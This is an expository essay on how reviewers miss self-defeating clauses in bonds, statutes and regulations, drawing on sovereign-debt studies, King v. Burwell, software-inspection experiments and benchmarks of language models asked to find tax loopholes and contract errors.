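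Spellbook concludes that human review hasn't improved in 20 years, because the number of issues per contract barely changed between 2005–09 (1.15) and 2020–24 (1.29). But the rate could also have stayed steady if reviewers got better while contracts got harder to review.

Some faults may also survive because nobody reads the clauses that contain them. The survey found a 2005 amendment to a bank's charter in which someone had typed an angry, obscene remark in the middle of a clause. The chief financial officer signed the document, and the remark is still there. Anyone who read the clause with any attention would have noticed it, so presumably nobody did. Experiments measure what people miss in text they have been asked to check, so they may understate how much gets through when reviewers skip pages.

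### A power that bondholders can't use when they need it

Governments borrow from foreign investors by selling bonds, often worth billions of dollars. Their lawyers start from the wording of earlier bonds, so a harmful clause can spread from one contract to the next. In *Contractual Landmines*, Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) studied 17 such clauses that they had collected while following debt crises for a decade. One side had used these clauses as leverage in negotiations. The researchers searched for them in 100 randomly selected bonds issued between 2020 and mid-2022. Every bond had at least one, and the average bond had nine.

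One of them concerns what happens after a government fails to pay:

1. The government misses an interest payment, which puts the bond in default.
2. Holders of a quarter of the debt can then "accelerate" it, which means demanding all of their money at once.
3. Most of the other holders would rather accept smaller payments than sue a government that has run out of money, so they negotiate a new deal.
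4. Holders of more than half of the debt can cancel the acceleration. This stops a minority from wrecking the deal or demanding extra money to go along with it.

In some bonds, including one issued by Uruguay, the majority can take the last step only if the default has been "cured, remedied or waived". Curing a missed payment means paying it in full. A government that could do that would probably not need a new deal, so the majority can protect the negotiations only when there is little need for them. The condition looks like ordinary caution, since it seems reasonable to fix a default before cancelling its consequences.

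The word "waived" may save the clause. The drafters presumably meant that the majority could waive the default itself, but the wording doesn't make clear who must waive it. Members of the minority could argue that the waiver must come from them. A court might reject that argument, but the threat of a lawsuit alone could delay a deal. Scott and colleagues found this fault in 86 of the 100 bonds.

Italy's bonds show how a harmful clause can arise. In 2000, any Italian bondholder could demand immediate repayment (acceleration) after a default, with the sensible condition that Italy had not already cured the default. By 2005 Italy had adopted a system in which a large majority of bondholders could bind the rest. Its bonds let two-thirds of the holders cancel an acceleration, but only if the default had been cured or waived. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have recognised the cure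 condition and might have seen no reason to question it. The condition was still there in 2010 but had been removed by 2019. Italy and its banks had used the same lawyers throughout, and Scott and colleagues could not establish what prompted the correction.

Language models could easily repeat this kind of mistake, because they learn from existing documents. A model drafting a typical bond would probably include the condition, and a reviewer who checked the draft against other recent bonds would find the same condition in most of them.

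### Why the lawyers left the clauses in

Scott and colleagues sent their list to 31 leading specialists in government debt and asked how the clauses arise and why they persist. Many blamed haste. Banks want to sell bonds while the market is favourable, and neither side wants to wait while lawyers argue about a default that will probably never happen. Fast drafting predates language models. In 2007 a senior partner said his firm's software let junior lawyers produce one of these contracts in three and a half minutes.

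Inexperience was another common explanation. Many lawyers who draft government bonds work mostly on company bonds and have never dealt with a government's default. Some clauses came from company bonds in the 1990s and make little sense for a country, which can't go into liquidation. The people who approve the contracts also have little reason to worry about distant risks. The officials may have left office by the time of a default, and the banks sell the bonds to investors almost immediately.

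Even a lawyer who sees a problem may not be able to fix it, because investors expect standard wording and may distrust a bond that departs from it. One veteran recalled pointing out an error to a young lawyer on the other side, who was too frightened to change the standard form and had no authority to do so. The clause stayed in, so spotting the error did not help the people who bought the bond, although an experiment would count it as a detection.

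Some of the specialists defended particular clauses as deliberate compromises. In one negotiation, a government's attorney general doubted that New York law could decide whether the government had properly authorised the loan, while the banks' lawyers wanted New York law to govern everything. The two sides settled on a vague exception and closed the deal. The lawyer who described this worried that such exceptions later spread to bonds that don't need them.

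The specialists denied that anyone slips in wording to gain an advantage. The most that one of them had seen was a lawyer not fighting hard to correct language that helped the client. Scott and colleagues are more suspicious, partly because the clauses that favour governments are generally more common in the recent bonds than in 75 issued between 1990 and 1995.

| Clause | Harmful version | Who gains | 1990–95 | 2020–22 |
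|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of obvious errors | The government alone decides whether a change harms bondholders. | Government | 20% | 67% |
| Exceptions to the government's waiver of immunity from seizure | Creditors can't seize property that the state needs in order to function. | Government | 28% | 55% |
| Extent of that waiver | It applies as far as "applicable law" permits, which might include the government's own law. | Government | 31% | 39% |
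| Default triggered by other unpaid debts | Any unpaid debt counts, even a firefighter's disputed salary. | Creditors who want to block a deal | 26% | 11% |

The change in the third row is small enough to be due to chance, but the other changes are not. All four clauses resemble self-defeating provisions. The immunity exception, for example, could cover almost everything a state owns, leaving creditors with little to seize.

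Scott and colleagues explain the pattern by who attends the negotiations. A government's lawyers propose most of the changes, and the experienced ones remove errors that could hurt their client. Future bondholders have no lawyer of their own there, only the banks' lawyers, whose clients want to close the deal. The reverse-acceleration clause does not fit this explanation well, because it hurts governments yet was still in 86 percent of bonds nearly two decades after the market began adopting the system that made it harmful. They expect errors in new clauses to fade with time, but this one has faded slowly.

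### Faults that outlast their discovery

A harmful clause can stay in use for years after the problem is widely known, as the best-known case in this market shows. Most government bonds promise that they will rank *pari passu*, or equally, with the government's other debts. For years lawyers considered this harmless. Then creditors who had refused Argentina's offer of reduced payments persuaded the New York courts that Argentina could not pay the creditors who had accepted unless it also paid those who had refused. Those rulings began in 2011, but *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi et al., 2017) reports that meaningful revisions did not appear until late 2014. In the meantime, governments issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the old wording.

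Corrections can also introduce new faults. By 2015 Mexico had rewritten its clause to rule out the reading that had hurt Argentina. In the same revision it dropped the definition that limited which debts the clause covered, although the correction did not require this. The same two law firms had worked on Mexico's bonds for 20 years. An agency that finds a bad clause in an AI draft therefore needs to review the corrected version too, especially if it asks the model to make the correction.

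Other clauses seem to have gone unnoticed until somebody had a reason to look. Russia's bonds traded at or above face value before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Once sanctions made a default certain, readers found more than half a dozen harmful clauses in the bonds. Scott and colleagues also report, as a preliminary result, that bond prices moved when the Financial Times published articles about such clauses in the bonds of countries in distress. If investors had already known about the clauses, the articles should have had little effect. Credit Slips' *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012) remarks that it isn't clear anyone reads these long contracts.

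The figures from the bond study do not measure how often reviewers miss harmful clauses. Lawyers copy bonds from one another, so a few early misses may account for most of the 86 bonds with the reverse-acceleration fault. The researchers chose the 17 clauses because those clauses had caused trouble, and they could not count harmful wording that lawyers had deleted from drafts. Courts might also reject some of the harmful readings. The study is better evidence that copying can spread one reviewer's mistake through most of a market.

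### "An Exchange established by the State"

Legislatures make similar mistakes, and one such mistake reached the US Supreme Court. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (Obamacare) was meant to extend health insurance to more people. According to the official summary of *King v. Burwell* (2015) on Justia, the Act relied on three reforms that work only together. Insurers could no longer refuse sick people or charge them more. Most people had to have insurance or make a payment to the tax authorities, unless insurance would cost more than 8 percent of their income. Tax credits made insurance cheaper for people with low and middle incomes.

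In the 1990s, some states had tried the first reform without the other two. Healthy people waited until they fell ill before buying insurance, which left insurers with mostly sick customers. In what economists call a death spiral, premiums rose, more healthy people dropped out, and insurers left the market.

The Act also called for each state to have an exchange where people could compare and buy insurance. If a state did not set one up, the federal government would establish "such Exchange". But the section on tax credits offered the credits only to people who had enrolled through "an Exchange established by the State". By 2015 only 16 states and the District of Columbia had created exchanges, and the other 34 states had federal ones.

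Taken literally, the phrase would have removed the tax credits in those 34 states. Without the credits, insurance would have cost many people more than 8 percent of their income, so they would no longer have had to buy it. That would have left only the rules for insurers in place and recreated the conditions for a death spiral. The New York Times reported the government's estimate that more than six million people would have been affected.

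The phrase is harmless in a state with its own exchange, and each provision makes sense on its own. To see the problem, a reader had to combine a tax provision with the rule on federal exchanges, then work out what would happen to the insurance market if many states declined to take part. The House drafters caught a simpler version of the same fault in AI-written bills that defined "state" too narrowly.

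Four people in Virginia, which had a federal exchange, brought the case because they didn't want to buy insurance. With the credits, insurance would cost them less than 8 percent of their income, so the Act would require them to have it. They asked the court to rule that they were not entitled to the credits.

The court ruled against them by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, first argued that the phrase was ambiguous in context. The words "such Exchange" suggested that a federal exchange should be the same as a state one, and another section required all exchanges to tell people about the tax credits, which would make little sense if some exchanges had none to offer. He then chose the reading that let the three reforms work together, because he found it implausible that Congress had meant the Act to destroy the markets it was trying to improve.

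Roberts acknowledged that the challengers' arguments from the plain meaning were strong. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his dissent that the court was rewriting the law because the literal version would not work as well as hoped (reprinted in The Health Care Blog, *King vs Burwell Supreme Court Backs Federal Health Law Subsidy*, 2015). Adler and Cannon, in *King v. Burwell and the Triumph of Selective Contextualism*, point out that Congress had defined "State" in a way that excluded the federal government. The challengers also argued that losing the credits would encourage more states to create exchanges. If Congress had intended that pressure, the phrase would have been a policy choice rather than a drafting fault.

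Agencies should not count on courts to make such repairs. This one came five years after Congress passed the Act, and three of the nine justices would have refused it. It also depended on finding an ambiguity. The pipeline rule defines a confirmed leak quite clearly, so a judge who wanted to save the 24-hour deadline would have less ambiguity to rely on. Contracts may be even harder to repair. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2023), in *Contractual Howlers*, say that most courts read commercial contracts literally, assuming that sophisticated parties have already removed the errors. Their study of Russian bonds found many gaps and glitches that contradict this assumption.

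The case doesn't show how well Congress reviewed the Act. The court noted that the Act contained "more than a few examples of inartful drafting", so other faults survived too, but there is no count of the faults staff corrected before the vote.

### Deliberate flaws in open-source software

Open-source software provides a rare example of how reviewers handled faults that someone planted in real work. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Maintainers review each patch and decide whether to accept it. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested this process by submitting faulty patches without telling the maintainers. After this caused a controversy in 2021, the university apologised and the researchers withdrew their paper.

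destinyland, in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quotes an account of the affair by the news site LWN. The researchers had tried to plant bugs in four patches, but one attempt failed and produced a valid patch. The maintainers accepted none of the three that contained real bugs. However, they did not always reject them because of the bug, so their detection rate may have been lower than three out of three.

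The maintainers then rechecked the university's earlier contributions, nearly all of which addressed real problems. They found most of the suspect patches acceptable but decided to remove some that had passed the original review. According to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, they reversed 37 of more than 150 patches, with help from over 80 developers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 435 contributions needed a second review. The share reversed was therefore between 9 and 25 percent, depending on which total is correct.

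These patches came from one university and often dealt with obscure parts of the kernel, so the share may not apply to other contributions. Still, it suggests that reviewers who keep out deliberate mistakes can miss honest ones, and that a second review can find faults the first one missed if there are enough reviewers and they have a reason to be suspicious.

In 2024 a much more serious flaw got through. Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered that someone had put a backdoor, a hidden means of unauthorised access, into xz, a data-compression package that many Linux systems use. It was already in two released versions, and reviewers had not caught it by reading the code. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he had noticed over several weeks that logins were using too much processing power and that a testing tool was reporting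 errors. He found the backdoor when he looked for the cause.

Freund had symptoms to investigate because the software was running. But bondholders can collect interest for years under a contract with a defective reverse-acceleration clause and discover the defect only when the government stops paying.

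## Trials of checklists, assigned reading tasks and review meetings

Since the 1990s, software researchers have tested whether reviewers find more faults when they work from a checklist, follow an assigned procedure or discuss the document in a meeting. Most of these trials used requirements documents, and most of the reviewers were students.

### Three ways of reading the same specifications

In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an experiment with 48 graduate students in computer science. Porter and Votta then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telephone-equipment company, and reported the results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

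Teams of three inspected two specifications. One, 24 pages long, described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator. The other, 31 pages long, described a car's cruise control. The researchers planted no faults but counted 42 natural ones in the first document and 26 in the second. Each reader had two hours alone with a document, and the team then met for up to two hours to compile a joint list. Each team used one of three methods:

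- Ad hoc readers got a list of eight kinds of fault, such as missing functions and inconsistent information, and no further help.
- Checklist readers also got about 30 questions, the same for everyone.
- Scenario readers each followed a different written procedure. One member of the team looked for inconsistent data, another for functions that work incorrectly, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

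The table gives the average share of faults that a team reported, worked out from the published result for each team.

| Method | Student teams | Professional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc reading | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist reading | 33% | 16% |
| Scenario-based reading | 51% | 38% |

Porter and Votta report that scenarios brought a rise from 35 to 51 percent among students and from 21 to 38 percent among professionals. The lower figure in each pair is the average for the ad hoc and checklist teams. Students did not do significantly better with checklists than with ad hoc reading, and professionals did significantly worse. The professionals' result comes from only four inspections with each method, so it is weak evidence that checklists do harm.

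The professionals found fewer faults than the students with every method, so student experiments may not understate what working professionals would find. However, the students may have had an advantage here because they were taking a course in formal methods and most of each specification was in a formal table notation. Kantorowitz and colleagues described what appears to be the same experiment but said the professionals did better.

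Even the ad hoc readers had more help than many people who check AI drafts. They had attended lectures on inspection, practised on a specification for elevators and received the list of fault types. The detection rates are probably also too high, because a later team in Linköping, Sweden, listed more faults in the same two documents.

### From a question to a procedure

The idea behind scenarios came from David Parnas and David Weiss, who proposed "active design reviews" in 1985. They argued that ordinary inspections suffer because nobody has a specific responsibility or a systematic way of meeting it. An active design review splits the work into several small reviews, usually with one or more people concentrating on a single type of fault. Each reviewer reads for one purpose and answers a questionnaire written for it.

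Porter, Votta and Basili made their scenarios by turning checklist questions into procedures. One checklist question was "Are the described functions sufficient to meet the system objectives?" A reviewer of the pipeline rule could quickly answer yes to the legal equivalent of this question, because a report within 24 hours sounds early enough to warn the emergency services.

The scenario for missing functions requires more work. For each requirement, the reader lists the events that the system monitors and looks for a sequence of them that would produce no output. In the pipeline rule, one such sequence is a leak followed by an investigation that the operator opens and never closes. The scenario for incorrect functions includes a similar search for a state that the system can enter but never leave, which programmers call a deadlock. A leak under investigation can be in that state.

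*An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) lists four weaknesses of checklists. The questions usually come from past faults, so readers may overlook new kinds. There are often too many questions, with little guidance on how to answer them. Readers need not record how they reached an answer, so nobody else can check their work. Every reader has to check everything and may get lost in detail. The third weakness matters for AI drafts because a supervisor who receives a completed checklist can't tell whether the reviewer traced a definition or only glanced at it.

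Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. According to Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, scenario readers in the 1995 experiment found more of the faults that their scenarios targeted than other readers did, and about as many of the rest.

Unlike checklist teams, scenario teams had detailed procedures and divided the work among their members. The trial did not test these two differences separately, so a team that split the ordinary checklist into three parts might have done just as well.

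### Replications that disagreed

Three groups of European researchers repeated the experiment with students and the same two specifications. Regnell and colleagues summarise the results.

| Trial | Readers | Compared with | Did scenario readers find more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48 students | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
| Lucent, 1998 | 18 professionals | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
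| Bari, 1997 | 30 students | Ad hoc and checklist | No |
| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50 students | Checklist | Only in the cruise-control document |
| Linköping, 1998 | 24 students | Checklist | No |

Will Hayes combined the five trials in a 1999 meta-analysis. Laitenberger and colleagues report that the combined result favoured scenarios and was statistically significant, but that the size of the effect varied widely. Porter co-authored both trials with a clear positive result, so some of the difference could come from how the researchers taught the method.

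Hayes suggested two other explanations. The American readers knew the notation better, and they were more likely to have driven a car with cruise control, which was less common in Europe. The second does not fit the Strathclyde result well, because scenarios helped the European students there with the cruise-control document but not with the other one. The first is more plausible. In two of the replications, the researchers said their students lacked experience of the subject and "had to learn too many new things" at once. A reader who is still working out what a table means may have little attention left for a new procedure.

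### Reading as a user, a designer or a tester

Victor Basili and colleagues developed another kind of scenario, called perspective-based reading, and tested it at NASA in 1996. Each reviewer reads as someone who will have to use the document, instead of looking for one class of fault. A tester, for example, works out test cases from the requirements and notes where there is too little information to write one. For the pipeline rule, the perspectives might be those of an operator's compliance officer, a regulator's inspector and a fire chief, who would want to know when the fire department will be called.

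Results for this method are more consistent. Laitenberger and colleagues tested it with 18 practitioners, who inspected design diagrams for an online quiz and a shop's sales system. The documents contained 21 and 19 faults, some natural and some planted. Teams whose members read as designer, tester and implementer found 58 percent of the faults on average, compared with roughly 41 percent for teams with a checklist. The perspective teams also needed 58 percent less time per fault. However, the researchers wrote both the checklist and the scenarios that the perspective teams used, and some had already published work in favour of the method, so they may have put more thought into the scenarios.

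Three earlier trials compared perspective-based reading with ad hoc reading or a method that NASA staff already used, and all three found that it had some advantage. Using perspective-based reading, individual NASA staff found more faults in general documents, such as the requirements for a cash machine, but not in documents from their own field. In a 1998 Maryland trial with 66 students, the method helped readers with little or moderate experience but did not significantly help the most experienced ones. Experienced legal drafters may likewise gain little from a new method if they already have a good way of reading familiar documents.

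When the researchers in the NASA study pooled individual results to simulate teams, perspective-based reading did better on both kinds of document. Its inventors had hoped for this, since different perspectives are supposed to expose different faults.

Regnell and colleagues tested that assumption. They had 30 students read the requirements for either a cash machine, which contained 29 known faults, or a parking garage, which contained 30. A third of the students read as users and wrote step-by-step accounts of how someone would use the system. Another third read as designers and modelled its structure. The rest read as testers and sorted possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike.

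The three groups found about the same number of faults, and largely the same ones. In each document, the readers found 24 faults between them, 10 of which were found by readers from all three perspectives. Individual readers found about 25 percent of a document's faults on average. Together, the 15 readers of each document missed about a fifth of its faults, much as the pooled teams did in the railway experiment.

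The study may have been too small to detect a real difference between perspectives. Regnell and colleagues argued from a simulation that 30 students were enough, but they simulated ten readers per perspective for a single document. In the experiment, only five people read each document from each perspective. Their result therefore casts doubt on the assumption without refuting it.

Another trial supports the assumption. According to its abstract, *PBR vs. checklist* (2006) found that perspective-based reading was significantly more effective than a checklist, and that the teams using it overlapped less in the faults they found. Both results could be right, because readers with different perspectives may find many of the same faults and still overlap less than readers who share a checklist.

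Perspective-based reading may also work because it makes readers do something with the text, such as write a test case or trace how someone would use a system, and they may notice a gap when they get stuck. If this matters more than the variety of perspectives, an agency with only one reviewer could still benefit from the method. The experiment by Regnell and colleagues can't show whether it does, because it had no checklist or ad hoc group.

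### One instruction did more than the checklist

Checklists have also had mixed results for code. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, found no significant improvement from using a checklist. Other trials have been more favourable. In a study by Oladele and Adedayo, undergraduates with a checklist found more faults than ad hoc readers and raised half as many false alarms.

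A more recent experiment separates the effect of a checklist from that of just telling people what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) recruited 150 people online, 71 percent of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The participants reviewed 160 lines of a website's user registration code, which contained two planted security flaws. After certain database errors, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

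The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first got ordinary review instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. One of these three also got a general checklist with 22 questions, and another got a version with seven questions chosen to fit this code.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
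|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems (41) | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with 22 questions (35) | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with seven chosen questions (41) | 46% | 68% |

The paper gives the last figure as 61 percent, but 28 of 41 people is 68 percent. The checklist groups did not differ significantly from the group with only the instruction on either flaw. The shorter checklist nearly gave the answers away, yet more than half of the people who used it missed the password in the log.

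This is stronger evidence that a warning helps than Braz's earlier experiment with the missing numerical limit. Separate groups got different instructions from the start, so a second reading cannot explain the improvement.

Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, and the researchers excluded another 15. The remaining 150 reviewers may have been unusually conscientious, so people in an ordinary workplace might respond less to the instruction.

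An agency could copy the easiest part of this experiment by telling reviewers to look for provisions that would stop the rule from working, and giving them a definition and an example. The improvement might be smaller than in the table. Security specialists know both flaws well, and several people who missed MD5 after the instruction said they lacked the necessary knowledge. In the earlier experiment, too, a warning helped few of the people who had missed the less familiar flaw.

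### Why checklists and scenarios give mixed results

Some of the disagreement among these trials comes from how general the questions were. Asking whether the requirements are "clear and unambiguous" gives reviewers no way to test whether they are. But specific questions are not enough either. The seven-question checklist specified what to check, but it didn't have reviewers follow the password through the program and write down every place it went, as a scenario would have.

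The type of fault also matters. A reader who knows MD5 can recognise it in a single line, so a reminder to think about security may be enough. The password in the log takes more tracing because the line that writes it looks like routine error handling. The pipeline definition also needs tracing. Scenarios seem most useful for faults like these, if somebody has written a procedure for them.

Beginners may struggle to learn a procedure and a notation at the same time, while experts may already read in a way that works. A procedure may therefore most help reviewers who understand the subject but have no settled method. Many agency lawyers checking their first AI drafts could be in this group, because they know pipelines but have never had to search a complete and polished text for a missing deadline.

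How reviewers use a checklist may matter as much as what is on it. They can answer the questions from memory after reading the document once, and the trials do not establish how often they did. Braz and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking participants to work through every question and warning them about unanswered ones, but a ticked box doesn't prove that someone checked the code.

### What review meetings gain and lose

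Reviewers often meet after reading a document, partly in the hope that discussion will expose faults that everyone missed alone. Porter and Votta measured the effect of these meetings by comparing each person's list of faults with the team's final list. On average, meetings of professionals added 5.0 percent of the faults in the document but left out 6.7 percent that someone had already found. Meetings of students added 3.9 percent and left out 7.2 percent. In the water-level document, which had 42 faults, a typical meeting would find about two new faults and leave out about three that someone had already found.

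Porter and Votta suggest that people forgot what they had seen or let colleagues talk them out of it. They expected more to be lost in ordinary practice, where the meeting may come a week or two after the reading instead of a day or two. An agency can avoid most of this loss by collecting everyone's written comments before the meeting and requiring a written reason for dropping any of them.

Reviewers might find more faults if they spent the meeting time on a second reading. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues tested this in 1995 with 21 graduate students in seven teams, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. Teams that read the document individually a second time instead of meeting found 46 percent of the faults. Teams that searched for faults individually and then met found 23 percent, and teams that used the first reading only to prepare for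 the meeting found 19 percent.

These averages exaggerate the benefit of a second reading because four of the five inspections that included one used the water-level document, where students generally found more. It is fairer to compare results for the same document. On the water-level document, a second reading produced 47 percent, compared with 29 and 38 percent for the two kinds of meeting. On the cruise-control document, it produced 42 percent, compared with 23 and 15 percent. Several of these figures come from a single team, so the experiment is only suggestive.

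McCarthy's readers came back to the document for a separate session, which may help more than extending the first one. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with the costume-shop experiment, in which students had 40 minutes in one sitting and doubling the reading time made little difference.

Meetings have produced larger gains in other studies. McCarthy and colleagues cite two studies at AT&T in which about 5 percent of design faults and 33 percent of code faults were first found at the meeting. Some developers in the code study had used the first reading only to become familiar with the program, which left more faults to find at the meeting. Among the meeting discoveries for which the researchers had suitable notes, only 30 percent followed a visible group discussion. Reviewers may have found the rest by looking at the code a second time.

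A meeting can also remove false alarms. *PBR vs. checklist* found that meetings were much more important for checklist teams than for PBR teams, both for finding new faults and for eliminating false alarms. Eliminating false alarms could justify a meeting about an AI draft even if the meeting exposed no new faults.

Other changes to how reviews are organised have had little effect on detection. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), developers at Lucent carried out 88 inspections of code for a real product over 18 months. The researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers and whether one team or two inspected the code. Neither made a significant difference to the number of faults found, although the researchers abandoned single-reviewer inspections after seven attempts. Requiring the code's author to fix the faults the first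 team found before the second team began caused long delays without improving detection.

In a further analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) found that differences among reviewers, authors and pieces of code explained much more of the variation than the structure of the inspection did. The researchers concluded that better methods of detecting faults would help more than rearranging teams and sessions. None of the reviewers had a checklist or an assigned role, so the study did not test which methods work better.

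### A reading procedure for the pipeline rule

A typical checklist for a draft regulation might include the question "Are all reporting duties clear and enforceable?" A reviewer could reasonably answer yes for the pipeline rule. The following scenario applies the software research to turn that question into a procedure, which nobody has yet tested on legal drafts.

1. Write down the rule's stated purpose in one sentence.
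2. List every duty, with the person who owes it and the person it is meant to protect.
3. For each duty, write down every step from the event that should trigger it to the penalty for breaking it. Replace each defined term with its full definition.
4. Beside each step, name the person who controls whether and when it happens, and the latest date on which it can happen.
5. Wherever the person who owes the duty controls a step that has no latest date, describe what would happen if that person never took it.
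6. Report any sequence of events in which everyone complies but the rule fails to achieve its purpose.

For the 24-hour reporting duty, and assuming that the rule has a penalty clause, the reviewer's notes would look like this:

| Step | Who controls it | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe leaks. | Nobody | – |
| The operator investigates. | Operator | None |
| The investigation closes, which confirms the leak. | Operator | None |
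| The operator reports the leak. | Operator | 24 hours after the investigation closes |
| The regulator penalises a late report. | Regulator | None, and no report is late until the investigation has closed |

The problem is in the third row, where the operator controls the event that starts the deadline and has no date by which it must happen. A careless reviewer could still write "leak confirmed" without looking up the definition, so the third instruction requires the full wording. The finished table also lets a second person check the analysis without repeating the whole review.

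This procedure would probably also expose a missing recipient or penalty, because the reviewer would have nothing to write in that row. It would be less useful for finding an overly broad exception or the flaw in the grading measure, which need their own procedures. A team could give each procedure to a different person, as Porter, Votta and Basili did with their scenarios.

Dividing the work carries a risk, as Bamber and Ramsay found with specialised audit review. Their reviewers handled mechanical and conceptual errors separately, whereas a reviewer in this scenario would both look up a definition and judge its effect. Combining these tasks might avoid the problem, but only a trial could show that.

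A trial of any of these procedures would need one group that follows the procedure and another that is only told to look for provisions that defeat the rule. Without the second group, researchers could mistake the effect of the warning for that of the procedure. They should also record how long each group takes. In a trial in Trondheim, students who got more detailed instructions for perspective-based reading spent longer on the document but did not find significantly more faults.

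## Tests of a second reader who looks for ways to defeat the document

The scenario for the pipeline rule takes a reviewer through every duty in a fixed order. In an adversarial second reading, a person or language model can instead start anywhere in the text, and looks for a way to comply with it while defeating its purpose. Tax advisers have long read tax law in much this way for clients who want to pay less tax without breaking the law.

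### From purpose to route

The procedure has five steps:

1. Someone other than the drafter states the document's purpose in one sentence, using the original request or policy memo as well as the draft.
2. The second reader takes the part of a person whom the document binds, who would gain if it failed, and who will obey every word of it.
3. The second reader writes out a route to that failure, listing each act in order with the clause that permits it.
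4. Another person judges the route. The judge checks that the clauses permit each act, looks for other clauses that block it, and decides whether the outcome defeats the purpose.
5. The drafter repairs the text, and the second reader attacks the new version.

Having the second reader write out a route to defeating the document rules out vague objections such as "The definition of 'confirmed' could be clearer". Someone else should judge the route, because a reader who has spent an hour on it will want it to work.

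For the pipeline rule, the second reader could play the lawyer of an operator that wants to keep its leaks out of the news.

| What the operator does | What permits it | Judge's finding |
|---|---|---|
| It discovers a leak and opens an investigation. | No clause limits how long an investigation can last. | Permitted |
| It repairs the pipe but leaves the file open. | A leak is confirmed only when the investigation closes. | Permitted |
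| It reports nothing. | The 24 hours start at confirmation. | Permitted, and no other clause requires a report |

The regulator and the emergency services never learn of the leak, so the judge accepts the route. The second reader might also suggest sending in a blank form within 24 hours. If another clause lists what a report must contain, the judge rejects that idea, and the false alarm has taken up a few minutes.

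Suppose the drafter then requires operators to close every investigation within 30 days. The second reader, acting as an operator, closes the file on day 30 and reports on day 31. This complies with the rule, but the fire department learns of the leak a month late. To restore the early warning, the drafter would have to count the reporting deadline from a much earlier point, as the actual American rule does by counting from a preliminary evaluation.

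Playing an operator being graded should also help a reader find the flaw in the grading measure. No published trial appears to have tested the whole procedure on draft laws or contracts, but researchers have tested parts of it, mostly with AI as the second reader.

### Loopholes in tax law

Tax schemes are real examples of such routes. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 of them. Most came from the US tax authority's public list of schemes, and two exploited well-known flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax act. A tax expert needed at least nine hours per scheme to write down the starting facts, goal, steps and legal analysis, even though public sources had already described the general idea. Discovering a route in a long regulation and then checking it could easily take a person longer.

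The researchers also made a broken version of each scheme by changing one step so that the scheme would certainly fail. They then asked four models whether each scheme was "viable", meaning it had a reasonable legal basis even if a court might reject it.

| Model | Original schemes called viable, of 36 | Broken schemes called viable, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
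| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

An expert would not have called any of the broken schemes viable. When the researchers asked whether the schemes were legally correct, a stricter test, the first three models rejected every broken one, but the researchers had rewritten the broken schemes until those models rejected them. On the same question, the three models also rejected between 5 and 14 of the original schemes, though some of these might fail in court.

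All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better. Until someone shows that they do, an agency should have a person judge whether each suggested way to defeat the document would succeed. A model that accepts a third of the suggestions that would fail would lead drafters to repair clauses that already work.

None of the models consistently invented workable schemes either, but o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, generated one that appears to be new. The same researchers had predicted this in 2022, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). Their original proposal, *Shelter Check*, was that Congress or the Treasury should use AI to find schemes and close them. It also warned of a "huge, silent hit to the treasury" that could result if large accounting or law firms had the technology first. Pipeline operators could likewise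 run an adversarial reading of a new rule on the day it is published, whether or not the agency has done so.

Another approach comes closer to running a law as a program. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a loophole in a test case by simulating what taxpayers could do under formalised rules. The main obstacle was turning legal text into those rules, because even large language models did not do this well enough. A bad translation could also leave the document's fault out of the rules, for example if the translator assumed that every investigation eventually closes.

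### Yes to nearly every contract

Early results with AI as a general checker were poor. In late 2024, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check data taken from ten documents against the originals, and it caught two of 39 deliberate errors (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, 2025).

The largest test on contracts is *Better Call CLAUSE*, for which researchers at Arizona State University used AI to alter more than 7,500 contracts. They introduced ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural flaws and inconsistencies. Some changes made a contract contradict itself, and others made it contradict the law. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

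In the simplest task, a model answered yes or no to whether a contract contained any discrepancies. In one of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for at least 90 percent of the altered contracts, but only about half of its yes answers were correct. The published rates imply that it also answered yes for roughly 95 percent of the unaltered contracts, so a program that always answered yes would have done about as well.

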